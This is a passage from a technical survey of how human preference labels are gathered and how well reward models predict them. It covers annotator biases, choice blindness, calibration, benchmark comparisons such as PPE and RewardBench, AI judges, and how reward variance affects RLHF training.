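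A separate problem arises when a response agrees with the user, because the annotator is often someone else. A response that endorses a user's political opinion may please the user, but the contractor labeling it may hold the opposite opinion. If contractors' opinions are spread evenly, the appeal of agreement partly cancels out in their labels, so the labels understate how much users like responses that agree with them. A developer who wants to predict users' choices would consider this a bias, but one who wants to avoid flattery might welcome it.

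### Wording and layout

How options are presented can also influence choices. Wu recounts an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and none mentioned its position as a reason.

Developers can largely remove position bias from comparisons by randomizing which response appears on the right. If 20% of answers go to the right-hand response regardless of content, random order splits those answers about evenly between the two responses, so they act like coin flips. Randomizing the order can't remove bias from length or tone, because those features stay with the response wherever it appears.

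*Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people who checked labels suggested by an AI. They showed a weak tendency to leave errors unreported, which saved them work. Paying a bonus to the best performers made no meaningful difference. The task had correct answers, so the result may not carry over to preferences, but an interface that shows annotators a suggested choice could create a similar bias.

The reworded prompts in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which were rated for harm from 0 to 100, allow a more direct test of whether individual errors cancel. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares the ratings for the two wordings of each request.

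| Request | Average, first wording | Average, second wording | People whose ratings differed by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives' education | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

For the app, more than a fifth of people gave very different ratings to the two wordings, but the changes went in both directions, so the errors cancelled and the averages differed by only about one point. For the reactor, a similar share did so, but more of the changes went in the same direction, so the errors didn't cancel and the averages differed by 15 points. A check on individual consistency would have given nearly the same result for both.

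Three pairs are too few to establish which outcome is typical. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and that judgment is debatable for the reactor pair. One version is about how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other is about how to maximize power while suppressing automatic shutdown. Some people may have had good reasons to find the first more dangerous.

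### Choices that people do not recognise

Wu tested whether annotators notice when their choice is misrepresented to them. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, Wu showed participants one response on a new page, labeled as the one they had selected as better, and asked them to justify the choice. On four trials per person, it was the response they had rejected.

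Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so they let 91% stand. Of the 50 people, 39 objected to none of their four swaps. The result resembles earlier experiments on "choice blindness", in which people chose between photographs of faces and failed to notice 87% of swaps.

The experiment shows that people don't closely check which response a system has recorded as their choice, so a developer can't rely on annotators to catch recording errors. It doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because participants had already made their choices when the swap happened, and an ordinary annotation system would have recorded them correctly. The page also showed only one response, while professional annotation tools often keep both in view.

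The justifications suggest that many people did remember something of their choice. Wu used language models, with some manual checking, to identify which response each justification described. In 69 trials (34.5%), participants didn't report the swap but described the response they had originally chosen. In 42 trials (21%), they described the substitute, and in 71 (35.5%), their comments were too vague to trace, such as "Good response. I like it". So 62% of the 111 traceable justifications for unreported swaps fit the original choice.

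Some participants may also have noticed a swap and decided not to complain. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people described the manipulation although they had not objected during the task. Wu argues that this makes no difference to the training data, because the false label goes uncorrected either way. That is true if the system has recorded the wrong choice, but whether participants noticed the swap matters a great deal for judging whether they had a preference in the first place.

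Wu also found that participants' choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, not far above chance. Many of these pairs may have been so close that participants had little reason to remember which response they preferred. Repeating the comparisons without deception would test this better by showing how often people make the same choice again.

### Labels without a settled preference

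Ghafouri and colleagues argue that before deciding how to combine labels, developers should ask whether the labels express preferences at all. They start from research on opinion surveys. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their answers to the same questions later. Many respondents apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. Survey researchers call such responses non-attitudes. Later research found that people also construct preferences on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind.

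Ghafouri and colleagues used these ideas to classify 44 PRISM cases, which they had selected because the scores conflicted. They counted 25 of the cases (57%) as non-attitudes, including all 18 that involved generic content such as greetings. The link between generic content and non-attitudes is partly a result of the method, because the coders considered the type of content when deciding whether a stable preference was plausible.

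Labels from people with no preference don't necessarily violate marginal unbiasedness. Suppose that, of 100 people shown the wedding pair, 48 prefer the note, 12 prefer the page, and 40 have no preference. If the 40 choose at random, the labels average 0.68 for the note, which correctly predicts what people would choose if forced but doesn't show that 40 of them have no preference. If the 40 all choose the page because it is longer and looks more thorough, the average falls to 0.48 and the page wins. People with weak preferences distort the average most when something irrelevant sways them all in the same direction.

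Defenders of standard practice reply that a statistical model can treat variable answers as probabilities. Ghafouri and colleagues partly agree, accepting that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that developers can reasonably train on. But they object that a noise model doesn't distinguish this person from someone who has no view or someone whose answer depends on the order of the options. The first person's label is worth keeping, the second's is worth dropping, and the third's calls for a better interface. To tell the three cases apart, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items and, for important datasets, adding reworded versions of some items.

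### Checking the 18.6% figure

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators reversed 18.6% of the majorities in PluriHarms. The figure comes from a simulation described in an appendix. For each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and classified the prompt as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. They drew from all the annotators, then from the more consistent half, and then from the less consistent half. Compared with drawing from all the annotators, the majority changed on 17 prompts when they used the more consistent half and on 11 when they used the less consistent half.

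PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 prompts is 11.3%. Adding the two counts gives 28, or 18.7%, which is suspiciously close to the published 18.6%, but the counts come from different filters. The 17 prompts would also be about 18.6% if the simulation used only 91. Otherwise, 11.3% is the better estimate of the effect of removing inconsistent annotators.

Removing the consistent half changed 11 prompts, so much of the effect comes from discarding half the annotators, regardless of which half. Comparing these results with those from removing randomly chosen halves would show how much is due to inconsistency.

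The researchers also use "inconsistency" in an unusual sense, to mean variation across different prompts rather than across repeated answers to the same prompt. They grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme compared with random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who finds one privacy prompt harmless and another very harmful therefore looks inconsistent. But Li, Mire and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts at 11 levels of harm, so a perceptive annotator should rate prompts on the same theme differently.

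Ghafouri and colleagues take the more consistent half's higher harm ratings as evidence that inconsistency is not symmetric noise. But on a scale with fixed ends, symmetric noise could also produce this difference. Random answers between 0 and 100 average 50, so if careful people's ratings average more than 50, careless answers will lower a group's average and make the group look more permissive, even if nobody in it meant to be.

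One objection to filtering is that it changes whose views count. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the difference in inconsistency between people, so filtering would probably not remove many more members of one demographic group than another. But it does remove people who rate prompts as less harmful, and the dataset is meant to measure opinions about harm. Filtering makes the average more accurate if those people were careless, but less accurate if they were making finer distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

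### Who annotates

Even flawless labels estimate p only for the kind of people who provide them. Hosking and colleagues required native English speakers with a 100% approval rate on Prolific, and Wu required fluent English, an approval rate of at least 95% and a desktop computer. These rules help to exclude careless workers, but they also exclude many chatbot users.

Li, Mire and colleagues found that people who used social media more often or had more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. Demographic and psychological traits accounted for 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included interactions between traits. In a separate analysis, features of the prompts accounted for 27%.

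A share of 2.3% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15 between the ratings and the prediction from traits. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, a pool whose predicted ratings are one standard deviation higher than the population's would rate prompts about 4.5 points higher on average. A shift this small would change the majority only on close prompts. The shift could be larger on individual topics. PluriHarms also can't show how far its own 100 annotators differ from the public in ways it did not measure.

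*Bias in the Loop* found that annotators' attitudes towards AI, a trait developers rarely record, affected how they handled AI's suggested labels, even though the task had right answers. More than half of the annotators skipped the survey that measured these attitudes, and they performed like the respondents who liked AI more. People who sign up to judge chatbot responses may likewise be more favourable to AI than the public.

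Developers can correct for known differences between a pool and the population by weighting the labels. Suppose p for some pair is 0.9 among people under 40 and 0.4 among older people. A pool that is 80% under 40 gives labels that average 0.8, but if half the population is under 40, p is 0.65. Counting each older annotator's label four times as much as a younger one's corrects the average to 0.65. This works only for recorded traits, and only if the older people who annotate have similar preferences to the older people who don't. The low figures in PluriHarms suggest that the usual demographic questions would account for only a small part of people's disagreements.

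### Estimating what other people prefer

Liu and colleagues propose a guideline in which "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. Annotators who follow it must estimate other people's preferences.

One obstacle is that people tend to expect others to choose as they do. In *The False Consensus Effect* (1977), Ross, Greene and House asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Whether they agreed or refused, students tended to think that most others would make the same choice. People who choose the wedding note would presumably give a higher estimate of its popularity than people who choose the page.

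This tendency isn't necessarily irrational, because one's own taste is some evidence about other people's. Suppose that an annotator begins by considering every value of p equally likely and then learns one person's preference, namely their own. By Bayes' rule, people who prefer the note should estimate p at 2/3, and people who prefer the page should estimate it at 1/3. If p is really 0.8, these estimates average

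0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6.

So even ideal reasoners would give labels that are too low by 0.2 on average. If each person also knew the choices of nine other randomly chosen people, the average would rise to 0.75, which is still biased. If the original estimates are rounded to a five-level scale, 80 people answer "slightly better" and 20 answer "slightly worse", for an average of 0.65. The same people would give identical labels if they ignored the guideline and reported a slight personal preference.

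The estimates are nevertheless calibrated if every value of p is equally common across pairs. Among all the pairs for which a person says 2/3, p really does average 2/3. Calibration averages p over the pairs that receive a given estimate, while marginal unbiasedness averages the estimates that different people give for one pair. If Z is the estimate, calibration implies that E[Zp] = E[Z²], and unbiasedness implies that E[Zp] = E[p²]. If both hold, then

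E[(Z − p)²] = E[Z²] − 2E[Zp] + E[p²] = 0,

so every estimate must equal p exactly. Annotators who don't already know p can't be both calibrated and unbiased. Training them to make well-calibrated estimates, as one might train weather forecasters, would therefore teach them to break the assumption that the theory of graded labels requires. A developer could undo the compression towards 0.5, but only after polling enough people on some pairs to measure it.

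Another option is to ask annotators for both their own choice and an estimate of other people's choices. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*, uses the second answer to reward honesty in the first. Each person's score for choosing an answer is

log(actual share who chose it / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean, and people also earn points for accurate predictions. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Someone who prefers the page will usually expect it to be more popular than other people do, and so will expect an honest answer to earn more. Prelec proved that if the group is large and its members start from the same beliefs and reason in this way, no one expects to gain by lying when everyone else is honest.

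With the predictions from our example, 80% of people choose the note, while the average prediction for it is 58%, so choosing the note scores log(0.80 / 0.58) = 0.32. Choosing the page scores −0.65. A person who prefers the page therefore scores badly by answering honestly on this pair, but couldn't have known that in advance. Because they estimated the note's popularity at 1/3, they would have expected to score 0.77 more by answering honestly than by lying.

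The developer can then train on the binary choices, which don't need to be corrected for poor estimates of other people's preferences. The scoring rule encourages annotators to answer sincerely, but it doesn't correct the error when an annotator sincerely prefers the etiquette page because its made-up rule sounded authoritative.

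## Reward models' measured accuracy on human preferences

One reward model matches about 98% of the labels on a popular test set in which someone has checked which response in each pair is better. It matches about 80% on another, in which each label is a single vote from a member of the public. Only the votes are samples from p, the population preference probability, and a model can score well on them while estimating p badly.

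### Single votes from the public

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, ask two anonymous chatbots a question and vote for the better response. In 2024 LMArena turned some of these votes into a test called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). According to LMArena's announcement, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, PPE has 16,038 votes from 6,120 people on responses from 20 language models, with one vote per pair of responses. The announcement gives no rule for ties.

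On the hard prompts, about a third of the set, the most accurate reward model matched 66.6% of votes, and a panel of language-model judges matched 68.6%. A baseline that rewards length matched 59.8% and beat five trained reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters.

A year later, *Skywork-Reward-V2* reported 77.3% for a model with 8 billion parameters and 79.8% for an experimental version, both above the ceiling of just below 70% that the earlier results might have suggested. The best earlier open reward models it tested scored 64.2%. A September 2026 comparison in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) contains no higher score, and the paper's own two models scored 62.5% and 63.0%. Many of the older models' scores in these later tables match LMArena's hard-prompt scores to within about a tenth of a point, so the newer scores may also cover only the hard prompts.

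PPE has no repeated votes, so its accuracy ceiling can't be computed. The best score, 79.8%, still gives a lower limit on that ceiling, since a predictor can exceed the ceiling only by luck. If the score is sound, two random voters would have to agree on at least 68% of pairs, so the 63% agreement rate for HH-RLHF, which would cap accuracy at 75.5%, can't apply to these votes.

A leak of test data into training could also produce a high score. The Skywork team trained on 26 million pairs from public collections, but first removed any pair that shared 13 consecutive words or word fragments with a test prompt. A later search for shorter matches found no further contamination.

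*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, June 2026) tested two reward models on other Arena votes: Arena's unreleased 32-billion-parameter model, trained on over five million human comparisons, and a public 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model. The test excluded ties. It had 120 to 376 pairs per domain, so the margins of error are about 4 to 8 percentage points.

| Domain | Arena's model | Public model | Gap in points |
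|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 73.9% | 57.3% | 16.6 |
| Mathematics | 87.5% | 70.8% | 16.7 |
| Specialist knowledge | 71.5% | 65.5% | 6.0 |
| Everyday requests | 74.2% | 59.6% | 14.6 |

The public model had scored 70.6% on PPE, 11 points higher than on these everyday requests. Arena's model had an advantage because it was trained on votes from the same website, and so from much the same population. Excluding ties probably raised both models' accuracy, because voters presumably declare more ties on close pairs, where even a perfect model often fails to predict the vote.

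The paper reports no repeated votes, so no ceiling can be computed here either. Some of the public model's error is reducible, since another model avoided about 15 points of its 40-point error on the same everyday requests, subject to sampling error. It is unknown how much of the 26-point error of Arena's own model on everyday requests is reducible.

### Dividing the error when agreement is known

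An agreement rate A lets us divide a model's error into three parts. The gap between 100% and the upper limit on the ceiling is certainly irreducible. If the model scores below A, the gap between its accuracy and A is certainly reducible, because the ceiling is at least A. The rest of the error could be reducible or irreducible. Two datasets from earlier sections have both an accuracy and an agreement rate.

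| | InstructGPT, unfamiliar annotators | HH-RLHF, Wu's smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.6% | about 67.4% |
| Agreement rate | 73% | 63% |
| Range for the ceiling from A | 73% to 84% | 63% to 75.5% |
| Certainly irreducible error | 16 points | 24.5 points |
| Certainly reducible error | 3 points | 0 |
| Undetermined error | 11 points | 8 points |

These divisions are rough because either agreement rate may have been measured on different pairs from those in the accuracy test, and the HH-RLHF rate is for annotators' agreement with Anthropic's researchers, not with each other. If the annotators agreed with each other 68% of the time, the irreducible part for HH-RLHF would fall to 20 points.

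MultiPref has four labels per pair, which can be used to put an upper bound on the accuracy ceiling. Wang, He and colleagues found judgements on both sides in 45.6% of its pairs, and settling the ties by coin flip could only raise that share. Four independent votes all match with probability p⁴ + (1 − p)⁴, so if they match on at most 54.4% of pairs, A is at most 0.76 and the ceiling at most 0.86. Any model that predicts a forced choice on these pairs would then have an error rate of at least 14%. The paper doesn't report any reward model's pairwise accuracy on MultiPref to compare with this limit.

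### Test sets with a verified answer

Most reward-model benchmarks avoid disagreement by using pairs with an established answer. The table compares the experimental Skywork model with INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter model that had the highest average score among earlier open models. All the scores come from *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

| Test set | Where the labels come from | Skywork, 8 billion | INF-ORM, 70 billion |
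|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Semi-automatic pairs, checked by people | 97.8% | 95.1% |
| RewardBench 2 | New human prompts, harder choices | 86.5% | 76.5% |
| RM-Bench | Near-identical pairs, one with an error | 96.0% | 75.4% |
| PPE Correctness | Answers a program can check | 87.2% | 64.4% |
| JudgeBench | Difficult questions with known answers | 83.4% | 70.2% |
| RMB | GPT-4's ratings, verified by people | 89.3% | 70.5% |
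| PPE Preference | One vote per pair | 79.8% | 64.2% |

RewardBench has 2,985 test items, and by 2025 many models scored above 90% on it. In RewardBench 2, its 2025 successor, models must pick the best of several responses instead of the better of two, so random guessing scores below 50% and the results aren't comparable with pairwise accuracy. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original, on average. The highest overall score in the 2025 comparison is 86.5%, from an experimental Skywork model. Across the benchmark's six categories, that model's scores include 83.9% on Ties and 67.8% on following precise instructions. The September 2026 comparison leaves this model out, and its highest score is 78.2%, from another Skywork model.

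A verified label corresponds to p = 1. A model counts as correct on such a pair if it gives the right response any probability above one half, so the score doesn't measure whether the model distinguishes p = 0.6 from p = 0.95. A set that required three annotators to agree would exclude the wedding pair almost half the time. A model that treated every majority as unanimous would lose no accuracy on the remaining pairs.

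A high score on verified pairs doesn't show that a model usually picks the response most people prefer. QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 94.4% on RewardBench but 52.3% on PPE Preference, barely better than chance. LMArena notes that the correct response isn't always the one people prefer. Suppose 60 people in 100 choose the page on etiquette because they believe its invented rule. A model that chooses the note would be marked right on a test of correctness but wrong on a test based on their votes.

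RM-Bench builds this conflict into its "hard" pairs, where the response with the error has the more attractive style. INF-ORM scored 80.0% when the styles matched and 54.0% on the hard pairs, while the experimental Skywork model scored 96.9% and 93.5%. If style sways many people, a reward model that had learned p for hurried readers should do badly on the hard pairs, and training for a better RM-Bench score may move a model away from that p. The Skywork model improved on both RM-Bench and the votes, so the two goals don't always conflict.

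Curation can also turn disagreement into consensus. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three annotators with doctorates independently ranked research reports, then discussed inconsistencies until they agreed. The underlying labels came from language models' scores, and the benchmark kept only pairs within 10 points of each other on a 100-point scale. Readers seem likely to disagree about such close pairs, but the final label records only the agreed order. *UXBench Pro* (2026) argues more generally that benchmarks built from curated preferences mainly test correctness or usefulness for training, not whether a reward model captures what different users prefer.

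### Strong and weak preferences

Pairs can also be grouped by how strongly the annotator preferred one response. Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 did this for its helpfulness reward model, which matched about 81% of labels marked "significantly better" and only about 55% of those marked "negligibly better" or unsure.

The low figure doesn't by itself show that the model was poor, because a model that predicted p exactly would also score 55% if people split 55 to 45 on the close pairs. Average accuracy depends heavily on the mix of pairs. With equal numbers from these two groups, the model would score 68%, and discarding the weak preferences would raise its score to 81% without any change to the model. Human consistency followed a similar pattern in the three-day retest.

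However, the same person gives both the grade and the label on the same occasion. Someone who strongly prefers the page on etiquette would mark it "significantly better" even if 80% of people preferred the note, so a strong grade is only rough evidence that a large majority agrees. To measure accuracy at different values of p, a developer would need several people's labels on each pair.

Pairs can also be sorted by the reward model's own confidence. Wang, He and colleagues built a model that produces many possible scores for each response, and measured how often one response's scores exceeded the other's. When they excluded the 30% of pairs on which the model was least certain, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 88.1% on RMB's helpfulness pairs and from 74.0% to 78.5% on its harmlessness pairs. The model's uncertainty therefore helps predict its errors, though those errors were measured against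 verified labels.

They also compared the model's scores with repeated human ratings of single responses in HelpSteer2. For helpfulness, the model's distributions were closer to the human ones than a single average distribution used for every response, with a distance of 0.80 points against 1.03 on a scale from 0 to 4. For correctness, the average distribution was slightly closer on two of three measures. The model's scores formed separate clusters, indicating disagreement, for 63% of the responses that polarised people, but also for 38% of those on which people nearly agreed.

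### How the annotation procedure changes the labels

The Skywork team had fewer than 20 trained annotators label pairs of responses over about nine months. Each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. For each pair, a language model first wrote a guideline describing what a good response should contain. Annotators had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code.

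To compare procedures, the researchers labelled their human-verified pairs again in four ways and counted how often the new label matched the verified one.

| Procedure | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models and people | 87% | 77% |
| Language models and people, plus similar verified examples | 93% | 84% |

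The last procedure added up to eight labelled examples similar to the new pair to the language models' instructions. This improved accuracy on subjective pairs by 7 points, whereas help from language models had improved people's accuracy on them by only 1 point. The examples came from the same verified collection as the answers, so the language models may have learned how this particular team decided matters of taste. Testing whether the models also learned what people generally prefer would require labels from a separate group of people.

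Better labeling procedures also produced better reward models. The starting model had an average benchmark score of 71.0. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score to 71.4. Labels from people who also saw the guidelines raised it to 72.1, and labels from the full procedure with outside tools raised it to 74.2. In a separate test, adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought almost no improvement.

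The experimental model was trained on extra pairs whose original labels the curation process had rejected and reversed. It scored 2.5 points higher on PPE Preference than the version trained without them. If most of the rejected labels had been honest minority votes, reversing them should have made the model overconfident but no more accurate. The gain suggests that many of them were mistakes, although the team did not check the reversed pairs further.

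This procedure makes the labels less useful for estimating p. Annotators discarded pairs when they couldn't decide which response was better, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* acknowledges that following a prescribed guideline may fail to capture minority preferences. Under such a rule, a label records which response best meets the guideline. There is often one right answer to that, so agreement and accuracy both rise, but the labels don't show what share of people would have chosen otherwise.

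### AI judges: the share or the side

A language model used as a judge usually just picks one response, so a single answer can at most show which response the majority prefers. GPT-4o matched 67.7% of the votes on PPE's hard prompts. On the Skywork team's subjective pairs, language models alone matched 63% of the verified labels, and people working alone matched 76%. AI judges therefore often get even the majority's preference wrong, at least as the Skywork team determined it.

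An AI judge's answers to a repeated question vary because a language model picks words with some randomness, and there is no reason for this variation to match the variation between people. If the judge chose the note in 80 of 100 attempts, that wouldn't establish that p = 0.8. Wang, He and colleagues collected 100 scores from one AI judge for a single contested response, and they clustered around one peak. This is only one example, but it fits the earlier finding that an AI judge picked a winner as often on pairs that divided annotators as on pairs that didn't.

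Developers often combine repeated verdicts in a way that removes any information about the share. The Skywork team asked each judge several times, kept its most common answer, and merged the answers of different judges. Suppose a judge chose the note with probability 0.8. Averaging its verdicts would preserve that probability, but the most common of five verdicts would be the note 94% of the time. A reward model trained on those majority labels would learn a score difference of 2.8 instead of 1.4, and more verdicts would increase it further.

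Judges are much better at ranking language models than at predicting individual votes. GPT-4o's verdicts on PPE's hard prompts ranked the 20 models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.96. An older Skywork reward model achieved 0.95, although it matched only 56.6% of individual votes. The length baseline matched more votes, 59.8%, but had a rank correlation of only 0.34. Averaging over many pairs cancels random errors but not a consistent bias toward length. Accurate rankings are therefore weak evidence that a judge estimates p accurately for any one pair.

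### Why a more accurate reward model can be a worse teacher

Developers build reward models mostly to train language models, but a reward model's accuracy only imperfectly predicts how well that training will go. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to reward variance, which measures how much the reward model's scores differ among the responses the language model is likely to write.

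Reinforcement learning makes responses with above-average scores more likely. Suppose a language model writes the note, the phone script and the page equally often. A reward model that scores them 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48 is as accurate as one that scores them 1, 0.5 and 0, because both put the responses in the same order, but training with the closer scores changes the language model much more slowly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance of the scores raised to the power −1/3. The closer scores have a variance 625 times smaller, which makes this minimum time about 8.5 times longer.

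They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow, while one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can make it fast if it gives a very high score to one good response. Because variance depends on which responses the language model is likely to give, the best reward model for one language model may be a poor one for another. These further results assume a simplified language model with a separate adjustable number for every possible response.

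The main experiment used several reward models to train Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true preference. The reward models differed in how many of their training pairs came from Pythia itself, and all the scores were put on a common scale.

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
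|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from Pythia | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from Pythia | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from Pythia | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with compressed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. Training with the compressed version of ArmoRM raised true reward more slowly than training with less accurate models, and for the first couple of passes one of the imperfect reward models raised it more than ArmoRM itself did. With longer training, the gains from imperfect models stopped sooner, and true reward could fall. The correlations come from only a handful of reward models, and "true" reward here means ArmoRM's score, which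 matched 60.6% of human votes on PPE's hard prompts.

In LMArena's experiment, which used real voters, accuracy was more useful. The researchers used nine reward models to choose among 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, then trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the choices with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes between the resulting models. Of the measures on the human-preference set, accuracy best predicted the outcome. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers judged each reward model by its weakest category of prompt, perhaps because training exploits weak spots.

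The two results are compatible because DPO here used only the reward models' choices, so the size of the score differences had no effect. Razin and colleagues likewise prove that when a reward model only picks the best of several responses, perfect accuracy is always optimal. The kind of accuracy also matters. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 93.8% on RewardBench, but the model it helped train was rated 1173, no better than its rating of 1178 before training. InternLM2-7B-Reward scored 87.6% and produced a model rated 1204.

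If most of a language model's likely responses are about equally popular, a reward model whose scores match p gives them similar scores, and the low variance makes training slow. Multiplying all the scores by a constant c multiplies the variance by c², but it has the same effect on the training objective as dividing the penalty for drifting by c. A developer can therefore keep scores that match p and adjust the penalty separately.

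### Same accuracy, different probabilities

As with the wedding pair, a reward model can overstate the size of every majority without losing accuracy, so high accuracy doesn't show that its probabilities are right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends testing reward models on calibration and downstream behaviour as well as on held-out pairs.

A reward model's calibration also depends on the test set. A model that is right on 97.8% of RewardBench pairs should assign its choices there probabilities close to 1. If it assigns equally high probabilities on PPE's human votes, where it is right 79.8% of the time, it is badly overconfident about human preferences. Good calibration on verified pairs therefore doesn't establish that σ(r₁ − r₂) is close to any population's p.

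Li, Huang and colleagues convert a reward model's scores into preference probabilities by rescaling them to a standard deviation of 1 and applying the sigmoid. They report calibration errors of 0.01 to 0.03 for their system's predictions of these probabilities. These errors don't show how closely the predictions match human preferences, because the comparison doesn't involve any votes. The rescaling also makes the typical score difference the same size whether voters are nearly unanimous or almost evenly split. A developer could instead test the converted probabilities against single human votes.
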